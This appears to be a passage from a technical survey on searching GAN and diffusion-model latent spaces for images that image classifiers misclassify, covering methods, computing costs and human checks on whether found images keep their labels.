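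On MNIST this didn't help enough. The successful changes had an average scaled length of 0.30 to 0.37, and they took the code into regions where the generator had no training. Zhao and colleagues report MNIST distances of 0.16 for the random forest and 0.20 for LeNet, on the same scale and also with 64 entries. Their random search may have found closer errors than the gradient search because it used a single GAN, which can turn one digit into another. The gradient search used a separate GAN for each digit, which makes it hard to turn a 6 into anything else. Some of the nearby "errors" that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore be digits that really had changed class, though differences in the classifiers and in the shortening step could also contribute to the gap.

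Speth and colleagues varied the starting range and the search radius. When every search started from the same central code and could not move from it, the classifier labelled all 43 traffic signs correctly. Drawing starting codes from between $-2$ and $2$, still without any search, gave 32.8% failures. Starting between $-1$ and $1$ and letting each entry move by up to 1.0 gave 90.8%. Codes far from the centre can decode into images that no longer look like traffic signs, and these also count as failures, so the setting with the highest failure rate is not necessarily the best.

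In their results, the effects of the radius and the number of steps also depended on each other. With 10 gradient steps, the failure rate was about 67% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, because ten steps of 0.05 can't move an entry further than 0.5. With 40 steps, the rate rose from 78.4% at a radius of 0.5 to 96.6% at a radius of 1.0. Anyone who reports a latent search should therefore give the step size and the number of steps along with the radius.

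### Latent search as software testing

Software testers distinguish a failure, which is a wrong output, from the fault that causes it. In a neural network, a fault is usually a set of badly learned weights, often the result of mislabelled or missing training data. Testers normally start by guessing what might go wrong, such as fog or glare, and build tests for it. A latent search doesn't need such a guess because it can vary anything the decoder has learned to represent. Speth and colleagues give this as their main reason for using it.

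The search's success rate varied greatly between signs. It succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on "bicycles crossing", but in only 15.8% on "stop" and 2.6% on "no entry", two signs designed with an unmistakable shape or colour. The classifier generally failed more often on signs with few training photographs. It had less to learn from, but so did the decoder, so the rates may partly reflect signs that the decoder drew badly.

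To test whether the search could reveal a known fault, the researchers gave wrong labels to training photographs with bright borders and trained new classifiers on the altered data. For the "no passing" sign, with 30% of the training images affected, about 1,000 of 2,000 randomly sampled images had bright borders. When the search ran against the faulty classifier, the number rose to about 1,200. The increase was in the right direction, but a tester who looked only at the images might well miss it.

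Grouping the codes of the failures gave a clearer result. In a classifier with 10% of its training images affected, one group of 385 failures lay close to the average code of bright-bordered images. The largest difference in any single entry of the code was 0.41 for this group, compared with more than 1.09 for every group of failures from the healthy classifier. Decoding the centre of the group of 385 produced a sign with bright surroundings, so a tester could have recognised the fault from one image.

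The test favoured the search, since they chose brightness partly because the autoencoder already represented it. The search can't find a fault that the latent code can't express, however long it runs. The same problem kept them from testing any classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, because the autoencoder blurred every image it rebuilt. Sharper generators, including the diffusion models that later searches use, remove part of that obstacle.

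## Searching diffusion models for misclassified images

GAN searches do poorly on varied photographs. *SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the loss of Song and colleagues to BigGAN, a strong GAN for ImageNet photographs, and produced images that fooled the classifier from only 14% of starting codes. Some images barely changed, and others turned into nonsense. Diffusion models make better pictures, but each picture takes many passes through a large network, so searching them takes a lot of computation.

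### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last step, $T$. An image of a 6 looks slightly grainy at step 1 and is almost entirely noise at step $T$. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image.

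To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards. One common sampler, DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model), takes steps of the form

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. The fraction is the model's current estimate of the clean image, and the last term puts back a little less noise than before. DDIM adds no new randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same image and can serve as a latent code. The older sampler, DDPM, adds fresh noise at every step.

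Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, run this process on a compressed image, which an autoencoder's decoder then turns into pixels. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) gives an example in which a compressed image with 64 by 64 positions and 4 values at each decodes to 256 by 256 colour pixels. The compressed image has 16,384 numbers instead of 196,608, which is still far more than the 64 numbers in the latent vector of Zhao and colleagues' digit GAN.

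Many of these models also take a text prompt. The software splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector, called a token embedding, for each one. A text encoder combines these vectors into a text embedding, which the denoising network receives at every step. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's effect by predicting the noise both with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference between the two.

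"Latent space" can mean several things in a diffusion model. A search can change the starting noise, a partly noised image, the compressed image just before decoding, the denoising steps, or the prompt's embeddings. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues eighteen papers that use diffusion models against image classifiers, and separates methods that perturb a frozen model's latents from methods that steer its sampling.

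### The cost of differentiating through denoising

Calculating how the starting noise affects the classifier's loss requires passing the gradient back through the classifier, the decoder and every denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation keeps the intermediate values from every step in memory, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of these values and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This saves much of the memory but adds roughly one more forward pass of computation.

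Lin and colleagues used 20 denoising steps and 20 updates per search, so each search ran forwards and backwards through 400 denoising steps. Making one 128-by-128-pixel image took about a minute and 22 GB of memory. The small decoder of Speth and colleagues took about 5 milliseconds per traffic sign, which is some 12,000 times faster, though on different hardware. Newer diffusion models that need only one to four steps would reduce the computation. A search can also save computation by denoising only part of the way, skipping the denoiser, or never differentiating through it.

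### Starting noise

The most direct search copies the GAN method. It fixes the prompt and looks for the noise that does the most damage,

$$\max_{x_T}\ L\big(f(G(x_T, y)),\, y\big)$$

where $G$ now stands for the whole chain of denoising and decoding, and $y$ is the requested class. As with a GAN's code, the noise has to stay typical of what the model had in training. A vector of 16,384 standard normal values has a length of about 128 and rarely differs from that by more than 2. If a search adds a change of length 30 at right angles to it, the length rises to about 131.5, which random noise almost never reaches. Rescaling corrects the length, but the noise can still contain patterns that the model has never met.

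When Lin and colleagues tried this search on Stable Diffusion, it succeeded in only 10% of runs. They suspect the long chain of denoising steps weakens the gradient. The steps of the search may also have been too small. If they used the same learning rate as in their main experiment, 20 updates of about 0.001 could move each noise value by only about 0.02, or 2% of its standard deviation. A longer search might succeed more often.

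*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adds noise to a real image and removes it in a single step, which avoids the long chain of denoising steps. The search then adjusts the noise within a fixed radius to raise the classifier's loss. With larger steps, the images became highly distorted but were still misclassified.

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, also start from random noise, but search over the weights of an added network. They copy some blocks of the diffusion model and add the copy's output to that of the frozen original. The connections start at zero, so the first image is the one the original model would have made. The search trains the copy separately for each test case until the classifier fails. They compute the loss on the finished image, so the gradient passes through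 all the denoising steps and needs checkpointing to fit in memory. They report 20–100% more relevant failures than earlier generative testing methods at a similar running time.

### Adding noise to a photograph and removing it again

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from a real photograph. Its method, DiffAttack, uses DDIM inversion, which runs the sampler in reverse to find the noisier image $x_t$ that would have led to $x_{t-1}$. Calculating $x_t$ exactly requires the noise prediction at $x_t$, which is still unknown, so DDIM inversion assumes that the prediction at $x_{t-1}$ is almost the same (*DIA*, 2025). This introduces a small error at every step. Chen and colleagues reduce this error by adjusting the embedding of the empty prompt until the model reconstructs the photograph well.

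They divide the sampling process into 20 steps and invert only 5 of them, so much of the photograph survives in $x_t$. Then they make 30 updates to $x_t$ to minimise

$$-\alpha\, J(f(x'), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(A) + \gamma\,\|S - S_{\text{fix}}\|_2^2$$

where $x'$ is the image after denoising and $J$ is the classification loss. The map $A$ shows how strongly the diffusion model links each part of the image to the class name. Evening it out should help the image fool other classifiers as well. $S$ records which parts of the image resemble each other, and the last term holds it close to its value for the unaltered photograph, $S_{\text{fix}}$, which preserves the layout.

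The number of inverted steps has the largest effect on realism. Chen and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Their unaltered photographs scored 57.8 against the ImageNet validation set. Attacked images scored 97.9 with 10 inverted steps and 66.7 with 5. The other controls lowered the 5-step score to 62.3.

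DiffAttack's main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. The attack cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 92.7% to 3.7%. The images altered to fool ResNet-50 also reduced the average accuracy of ten other classifiers from 89.4% to 39.2%. The best pixel attack reduced this average almost as much, to 40.9%, but had a worse score on FID, a measure of image realism (79.8 compared with 62.6 for DiffAttack, where lower is better). DiffAttack was weaker when it targeted Inception-v3, another classifier, which kept 13.9% accuracy.

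Each photograph took 14 GB of memory and 30 seconds, compared with 0.3 GB and 0.2 seconds for a simple pixel attack. A team that only wants to test its own classifier could probably drop the term in $A$, since the term lowered the other classifiers' average accuracy by only about one percentage point. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) keeps the inversion and the attack loss but makes the other terms, such as a penalty on the total pixel difference, optional.

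### Skipping the denoiser

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, use only the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion. They encode a photograph $x$, adjust the compressed image $z$ and decode it, minimising

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f(t_k(\mathrm{Dec}(z))),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(|x'_i - x_i| - \epsilon,\ 0\big)$$

where $x' = \mathrm{Dec}(z)$ and each $t_k$ is a random resizing and cropping, so that the error doesn't depend on one exact way of preparing the image. The search makes 150 updates with four such transformations each. After every tenth update, it slightly blurs the change to $z$.

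The blurring, the decoder's tendency to produce smooth changes, and the penalty on pixels that move by more than $\epsilon = 16/255$ should keep the image close to the photograph. The penalty is weak, however. It is averaged over all $n$ pixel values and has a weight of 10, so it would add only 0.4 to the loss if every value exceeded the limit by $10/255$. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, the reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about $20/255$ per value, which is above the limit. Changing $\epsilon$ from $4/255$ to $32/255$ also made almost no difference to the success rate. The autoencoder accounts for part of the change, because encoding and decoding a photograph without any search alters it by about $13/255$.

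The search fooled ResNet-50 on all 1,000 photographs. Across nine classifiers, including ResNet-50, its images fooled the classifier 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 51.1% for DiffAttack. But its changes are easier to see than DiffAttack's. Eight participants judged 19% of its images to be unmodified, compared with 57% of DiffAttack's and 91.5% of real photographs. Shaar and colleagues consider the study too small to be definitive. Blurring is a compromise between success rate and image quality. Without it, the average success rate was 98.2%, but the images were worse.

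On the same graphics card, this search took 38 seconds per image and DiffAttack took 68. Removing the denoiser saves time, but the search makes five times as many updates, which offsets part of the saving.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error has a simple remedy. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, decode both the original code $z_s$ and the altered code $z$, and add only the difference to the photograph:

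$$x' = x + \mathrm{Dec}(z) - \mathrm{Dec}(z_s)$$

Details that the autoencoder can't reproduce stay in the image because they were already in $x$. The search needs only the classifier's predicted label, and after 5,000 queries the images were nearly identical to the originals. For any one photograph, $z_s$ is fixed, so the search has only as many dimensions as the code. Khine and colleagues argue that using differences can double that number, but this holds at most for the set of all possible differences.

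### Steering the denoising steps

A search can also influence the image while the model is making it. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, start from random noise, request a class $y$, and push each denoising step towards a wrong class $y_a$:

$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the size of the random noise in that step and $s$ sets the strength of the push.

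The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Without the classifier, the next image comes from a normal distribution around the model's prediction. Requiring the classifier to assign the label $y_a$ multiplies that distribution by the classifier's probability for $y_a$. If the logarithm of that probability is roughly linear over the short sampling step, the result is a normal distribution of the same width, with its centre shifted by $\sigma_t^2$ times the gradient. In theory, the sampler still draws images of class $y$ but favours those that the classifier labels $y_a$. In practice, the classifier was not trained on noisy images, so the shift has little effect in the early steps.

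Each push needs a gradient through the classifier but not through any earlier denoising step, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. Once the image is finished, the method computes the gradient at that image, adds a multiple of it to the starting noise and runs the sampler again, for up to 5 runs on ImageNet and 10 on MNIST. This treats a change in the noise as if it produced the same change in the image, which is crude but takes little computation. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the method took 9.2 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 28.2 for DiffAttack.

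The same formula is also used in classifier guidance, where the push helps the model draw a class correctly. Pushing a 6 towards "1" can therefore produce a real 1. Only the generator's class label counteracts the push, so the outcome depends on their relative strength. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to look for MNIST images that really showed the wrong class. The participants flagged 102 of 1,000 images from the diffusion model and 425 of 1,000 from the GAN search of Song and colleagues. Very strong pushes produced noisy textures.

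On MNIST, the method fooled an ordinary LeNet 94.2% of the time. It fooled an adversarially trained LeNet 88.6% of the time, compared with 25.6% for a PGD attack on pixels. On ImageNet, it fooled ResNet-50 99.8% of the time, but its images had an FID of 16.2, compared with 12.3 for ordinary generated images. These success rates count every image that the classifier assigns to a class other than the requested one, even if the image really shows another class. Pushing away from the correct class, instead of towards a chosen wrong one, fooled other classifiers more often but raised FID to 22.8.

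### Changing one word of the prompt

In their main method, Lin and colleagues leave the noise $z$ alone and change the embedding of a single word. For the prompt "A high-quality image of a cat", they adjust the vector for "cat", $\hat e_k$, to minimise

$$L\big(F(G(z;\, e_{\text{text}})),\, y\big) + \lambda\, R(\hat e_k,\, e_k)$$

Here $F$ is the classifier, $y$ is the wrong class it should predict, and $e_{\text{text}}$ is the text embedding computed with the changed word. $R$ measures the distance from the original vector $e_k$. They find that $\lambda$ can be 0 for short searches, because 20 small updates can't take the vector far. They also moved an embedding in a random direction to check that a nearby vector still means "cat", and the image kept its class for small changes. That is limited evidence, because random directions usually do much less damage than the directions a search finds.

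The experiment covered ten ImageNet classes that ResNet-50 recognised well and that people could easily identify, such as broccoli, lion and forklift. Each class had 20 starting images, all correctly classified. In 43.5% of the 200 runs, the search produced an image that still showed the right class but that ResNet-50 misclassified. The first such image came after about 10 updates on average. Searching the whole text embedding succeeded in only 20% of runs, perhaps because much of the change went into words and padding that have little to do with the object. The successful images differed from their starting points in colour, background, viewing angle and style.

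The search seems to have done little harm to realism. About 6% of the broccoli images made during the search looked unnatural, compared with 8% of those that Stable Diffusion made without it. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) uses the same kind of search with an optimiser that carries part of each update over to the next.

Changing a word can also make the generator fail. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) adds an extra token to the prompt and optimises it to find cases where the diffusion model fails to draw the requested object. A search for classifier errors could find the same embeddings, and the classifier's loss alone doesn't show which of the two models failed.

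### Altered photographs and new images

| What the search changes | Method | What keeps the image realistic | Gradient through denoising | Reported cost per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Comparison by Lin and colleagues | Noise stays close to typical noise | All steps | Not given separately | New image |
| Added control network | Weissl and colleagues | Frozen original model | All steps | Not given here | New image |
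| Partly noised photograph | Chen and colleagues | Few inverted steps, fixed layout | 5 steps | 14 GB, 30 seconds | Altered photograph |
| Compressed image | Shaar and colleagues | Decoder, blurring, pixel penalty | None | 38 seconds | Altered photograph |
| Denoising steps | Dai and colleagues | Class label, small pushes | None | 9 seconds | New image |
| One token embedding | Lin and colleagues | Small change to one word | All steps | 22 GB, 1 minute | New image |

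The costs come from different graphics cards and image sizes, so only large differences mean much.

The last column probably matters most for training. As with GANs, a search around real images stays close to them, so 1,000 photographs give 1,000 similar images, with fairly reliable labels but little new variety. Starting from random noise can give a new scene with every draw, though much of that variety comes from the noise rather than the search. Lin and colleagues used 20 noise draws per class, so they could get at most 20 basic scenes per class, however many variations of each the search found.

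The two groups overlap because the number of inverted steps determines how much of the original photograph remains. With 5 of 20 steps inverted, the result is recognisably the same photograph, but with all 20 the search could change almost everything. Dai and colleagues also mention starting their method from noised training images.

These searches do not push each new failure to differ from earlier ones. To map a whole failing region, Gibson and colleagues fit a statistical model that predicts how strongly each input fools the classifier. They query some inputs near the edge of the predicted failing region and others inside it. On one 100-dimensional test function, they recovered about 23% of the region with 650 queries. Building a similar map for a diffusion latent, which has 16,384 values, would probably be much harder. A single token embedding might be a more practical space to try.

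Computing time limits how many images a training set can include. At 9 seconds per image, 10,000 images take about a day on one graphics card. If each search takes one minute and 43.5% succeed, the same number takes about 16 days. Adaptive augmentation also requires a new search after every round.

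## Checking that a found image really is a classifier error

A latent-space search stops when the classifier's prediction differs from the class the image should show. If the intended class is 6 and the classifier predicts 1, the classifier may have misclassified a 6, or the generator may have produced a 1. The attack loss is equally low in both cases, so someone has to check which model failed before counting the image as a classifier error or adding it to a training set.

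### Why a search collects generator failures

Generator failures would accumulate even without optimisation. Suppose that 0.5% of a generator's images don't show the requested digit, and that the classifier misreads 0.5% of those that do. If the classifier reads the wrongly drawn digits correctly, about half of all disagreements come from generator failures. If further training cuts the classifier's error rate to 0.1%, that share rises to 83%, although the generator hasn't changed. In adaptive augmentation the classifier should improve from round to round, so a found image may become less likely to be a real classifier error.

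Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, mention earlier work of their own in which images that fooled a good classifier were more likely to be invalid than images that fooled a poor one. A small pilot study by Zhao and colleagues suggests the same. They picked 20 MNIST digits, searched for errors of a random forest and of the more accurate LeNet, and collected 13 responses to each question. People thought that 88% of the images found against the forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those found against LeNet. When asked which changes looked more natural, they chose the latent search over a one-step pixel attack on LeNet 78% of the time. These questions were not about whether the image still showed the same digit. Zhao and colleagues assume that a small enough change to the latent code preserves the class, and say that a large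 change sometimes doesn't.

Song and colleagues argue in an appendix that the classifier is the likelier culprit. They consider a random linear map with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, whose weights are independent and at most $K$ in size. If no input moves by more than $\epsilon$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the average change per output is at most

$$\epsilon K\left(m + 4\sqrt{\frac{m^2\ln 2 + m\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

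This bound grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. For the same $\epsilon$ and $K$, it is therefore lower for a generator, which turns a few numbers into many pixels, than for a classifier, which turns many pixels into a few scores. With a code of 64 numbers, 784 pixels, ten classes and $\delta = 0.01$, the generator's bound is about 22 times lower. Song and colleagues conclude that a small change to the code is more likely to change the classifier's prediction than to change the digit.

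They admit that the assumptions are strong, and the weights of trained networks are not independent random numbers. An average over pixels can also miss a change of digit, because one extra stroke can turn a 1 into a 7 while leaving most of the 784 pixels unchanged. The argument covers only changes to the code, so it does not rule out a random starting code that already decodes into the wrong digit.

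### The formal test

Stutz and colleagues give a precise condition. An altered image $\tilde x$ of class $y$ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \ \text{ for every other class } y'$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of images and labels, so $p(6 \mid \tilde x)$ is the proportion of 6s among all real images that look exactly like $\tilde x$. The intended class must remain the most probable. Stutz and colleagues use this condition to dispute a published argument that accuracy and robustness must conflict, because the attacker in that argument can change the true label.

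The condition can accept ambiguous images. If $p(6 \mid \tilde x) = 0.55$ and $p(0 \mid \tilde x) = 0.45$, the answer "0" counts as an error, even though it would be right for 45% of such images. The image is then a doubtful training example, because the label "6" is only slightly more likely to be right than "0".

Nobody knows $p$ for real photographs, so human judgement has to stand in for it. Riccio and Tonella split that judgement into two parts. An image is valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the task, and it preserves its label if that label is the intended one. A clear 1 generated when a 6 was intended is valid but does not preserve its label. They also separate validity from realism, because a digitally altered dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

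### How a connected latent space produces in-between images

Some generator failures follow from the mathematics of the generator. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) assumes that each class, such as real 6s or real 0s, occupies its own separate region of image space. The latent codes, however, usually come from a single normal distribution, which has no gaps, and the generator is continuous, so nearby codes give nearby images. Moving in a straight line from the code of a 6 to the code of a 0 therefore changes the image gradually from one digit to the other, and some images along the way fall between the two regions.

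To turn this into a theorem, Jang and colleagues consider the set of images whose probability density is at least some threshold $\lambda$. If the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise in the data, there is a threshold $\lambda^*$ at which this set contains every class and no two classes share a connected piece. Suppose the codes come from a mixture of $n_Z$ normal distributions and the real data have $n_X$ separate pieces. If $n_Z < n_X$, the generator's set can't have the same number of pieces as the real one, so the generator produces some image where its own density is at least $\lambda^*$ but the real density is below $\lambda^*$.

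Random sampling may rarely produce images that lie between a "6" and a "0" in latent space, but a search tends to lead to them. Even a perfect classifier has to switch from "6" to "0" somewhere along the path, so a search that only requires the answer to change will always find something, whether or not the classifier has a fault.

Jang and colleagues checked the theorem on three toy datasets of points in a plane: two half-moons, three spirals and two concentric circles. Generators that ignored the classes produced points in the gaps, connecting the separate shapes. When each class had its own normal distribution of codes, the generated shapes were generally separate. They also moved points off the data and used the generator to move them back. The class-aware generators reduced the average error to between 23% and 29% of its previous value.

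For images, the class-conditional generator in Song and colleagues' search and the separate decoders of Stutz and colleagues serve much the same purpose. But a generator can ignore its class input when given an unusual latent code. Real classes are also not always separate. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that a 1 and a 7 in MNIST can be indistinguishable. Where classes meet, some in-between images are real data that no one can label with confidence.

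### Asking people what the images show

Song and colleagues ran the most thorough human check of a latent search. They showed each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and took the majority vote as the true label. The workers saw ten images at a time, each with a button for every class and an "N/A" button for images that looked illegitimate or fitted no class. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official labels, so careless labelling can't explain much of the results below.

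The first targets were two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. A certified classifier comes with a proof that, for a given image, no pixel change below a stated size can alter its answer. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the proofs limit any attack to a success rate of 35.0% on the first classifier and 5.8% on the second. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit against each classifier. The search returns only images that the classifier labels differently from the intended digit, so the success rate is the percentage of images whose intended label the vote confirmed.

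| Requested digit | Label kept, Raghunathan classifier (%) | Label kept, Kolter–Wong classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All | 86.6 | 88.8 |

The digit 1 stands out, plausibly because it has so few features that almost any addition turns it into something else. Classifiers may also classify 1s correctly so reliably that the search has to move far through latent space before the predicted label changes.

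If a team added the 10,000 images from either search to a training set without checking them, about 1,340 labels from the first search or about 1,120 from the second would be wrong. If the set also contained 10,000 correctly labelled originals, 5.6% to 6.7% of all its labels would be wrong. About 38% of the errors fall on the digit 1, where roughly half of the new labels are false. Wrong labels can harm accuracy, and here they would do so mostly for that digit.

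Song and colleagues then ran targeted searches against adversarially trained classifiers, with 100 images for each pair of requested class and wrong answer.

| Dataset | Accuracy on real images (%) | Label kept (%) | Label kept with added pixel noise (%) | Success of a pixel attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 10.4 |
| SVHN | 96.3 | 84.2 | 91.6 | 59.9 |
| CelebA | 97.3 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 20.5 |

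CelebA has only two pairs (female classified as male, and the reverse), so each of its figures rests on about 200 faces, and the gap between 91.1% and 86.7% could be chance. The digits have 90 pairs. Roughly one image in seven no longer matched its label, even though the generator received the class as an input and the search penalised large moves.

A majority vote also hides disagreement. All five workers chose the same label for only about 40% to 55% of the images, depending on the dataset. If 60% of people would read an image as a 6, most of a random group of five workers will label it "6" about 68% of the time. So some images counted as keeping their label are ambiguous and happened to get enough votes.

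An image that keeps its label may still look artificial. In a separate test, workers saw a generated image next to a real one and had to pick out the generated one, so guessing would give 50%. For comparison, Song and colleagues strengthened a pixel attack until it fooled the two certified classifiers about as often as the latent search did. Workers spotted the latent-search images less often (76.8% and 78.2% of the time) than the pixel-attacked ones (92.9% and 87.6%), which suggests the search images looked more natural, but workers could still usually tell them from real ones.

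### Whether the errors belong to one classifier

Once people have confirmed the labels, researchers can test the images on other classifiers to see how specific the errors are to the original one. Song and colleagues tested five other MNIST classifiers on the confirmed images from the attack on Mądry and colleagues' network. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

| Classifier | Real digits (%) | Confirmed images (%) | Confirmed images with pixel noise (%) |
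|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry network, adversarially trained (the target) | 98.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Same design, ordinary training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Raghunathan certified classifier | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Kolter–Wong certified classifier | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

The same network design with ordinary training classifies 95.1% of the images correctly. Most of these errors therefore come from one set of trained weights, and possibly from the adversarial training that produced them, rather than from any inherent difficulty in the digits. Other classifiers also agree with the human votes, which supports the view that the digits are legible. The two certified classifiers do worse, but their baseline accuracy is lower and these images differ from their training data.

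A search meant to help repair a particular classifier should find errors specific to that classifier. These errors are less useful for building a collection of images that are hard for classifiers in general.

### When the true label can be computed

Human votes are slow to collect and sometimes split, so Kindermans and Staats built a dataset that doesn't need them. Each image in *Squiggles* shows a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. The latent code sets the shape of the curve. In the version they study most, the code contains 1,200 numbers, which control 300 sine waves. A program calculates 100 points along the curve, works out geometrically whether the line through them crosses itself, and draws the points as a 60-by-60-pixel image. The program can recalculate the true label after any change to the code, so a change in the true label isn't mistaken for a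 classifier error.

A ResNet-34 trained on about 66 million images from an exact generator, with true labels, reached 98.75% accuracy. Projected gradient descent on the latent codes, tested at nine radii from 0.01875 to 4.8, did the most damage at 0.075, where accuracy fell only to 94.8%. A barely visible attack on the pixels cut accuracy to 12.86%. The latent search therefore added about 4 percentage points of error, compared with about 86 for the pixel attack.

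Unlike in pixel space, a larger radius didn't keep making the attack stronger. More of the true labels flipped, and some curves became easier to classify as they changed. A researcher who assumed that labels stay fixed would have counted many of those flips as successes and concluded that the attack grew stronger with the radius.

The remaining errors were mostly borderline cases. To measure difficulty, Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each image's latent code has to move to reach the boundary where the true label changes. About 6% of ordinary images lay within 0.01875 of that boundary, compared with 53% of the test images that the classifier got wrong. The errors found by the latent search were closer to the boundary than typical images, but not as close as the misclassified test images. Many look ambiguous to a person, which is why Kindermans and Staats call them excusable.

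How far this result carries over depends on the amount of training data, which was about 55 times the size of ImageNet's training set. With only some 33,000 images, the same training procedure reached 89.35%. A classifier trained on an ordinary amount of data probably has many more obvious errors for a search to find. But the result suggests that, as a classifier gets better, more of the genuine errors found will be images that people would also disagree about.

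### How other latent tools fare

Riccio and Tonella compared five published tools that generate test images for classifiers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels. Sinvad changes one entry of a latent code at a time, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of a generator's early layers. DeepJanus redraws a digit as a vector graphic and bends its lines. Each tool made 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all starting from the digit 5. Each tool except DeepJanus also made 20 for ImageNet, starting from "pizza".

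Two Mechanical Turk workers, from a total of 220, judged each image, and the study discarded an image if they disagreed about whether it was valid. The first figure in each cell of the table is the percentage of images judged valid, and the second is the percentage of those images that kept their label.

| Tool | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
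| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

On MNIST, people could read almost every image from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, but nearly half of those images showed a digit other than 5. Sinvad did worse on SVHN, where both workers accepted 67 of its 100 images as house numbers, but only about six of those 67 still showed a 5. The other supposed errors were mostly good images of different digits, which the classifier may well have classified correctly.

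These rates are much lower than those of Song and colleagues, perhaps partly because Sinvad makes larger moves. It adds a random value from a standard normal distribution, typically around 1 in size, while Song and colleagues let each entry move by only 0.1 on MNIST before a penalty applies. The generators also differ, so the comparison is rough. SVHN images also seem to be hard for people to label. DLFuzz changes pixels only slightly, yet half of its valid SVHN images lost their label too, which suggests that some of these small, cropped photographs were unclear to begin with. The ImageNet figures rest on very few images, as the two workers agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20.

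Generators can preserve labels far more reliably when their images aren't selected for fooling a classifier. *DILLEMA* (2025) presents a tool that edits photographs with a language model and a diffusion model. Mechanical Turk workers checked 300 of its ImageNet images and found only one that no longer matched its label. But the sample was drawn from all the generated images, not just those that fooled a classifier. If the classifier had failed on 60 of the 300, including the mislabelled one, the rate of wrong labels among failures would have been 1 in 60 instead of 1 in 300. That is still low, but a search that optimises each image against the classifier would presumably raise it further.

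### What each check misses

Human votes are the best check available, but they are expensive. Five votes on each of 10,000 images means 50,000 judgements, and adaptive augmentation would need a new batch every round. Requiring all five workers to agree removes many ambiguous images, but it discards about half the collection and would also remove many of the genuine errors near the true boundary. The wording of the question also matters. Weissl and colleagues report that people rated their diffusion images up to 90% more realistic than those of earlier tools, but this doesn't establish that the images kept their labels.

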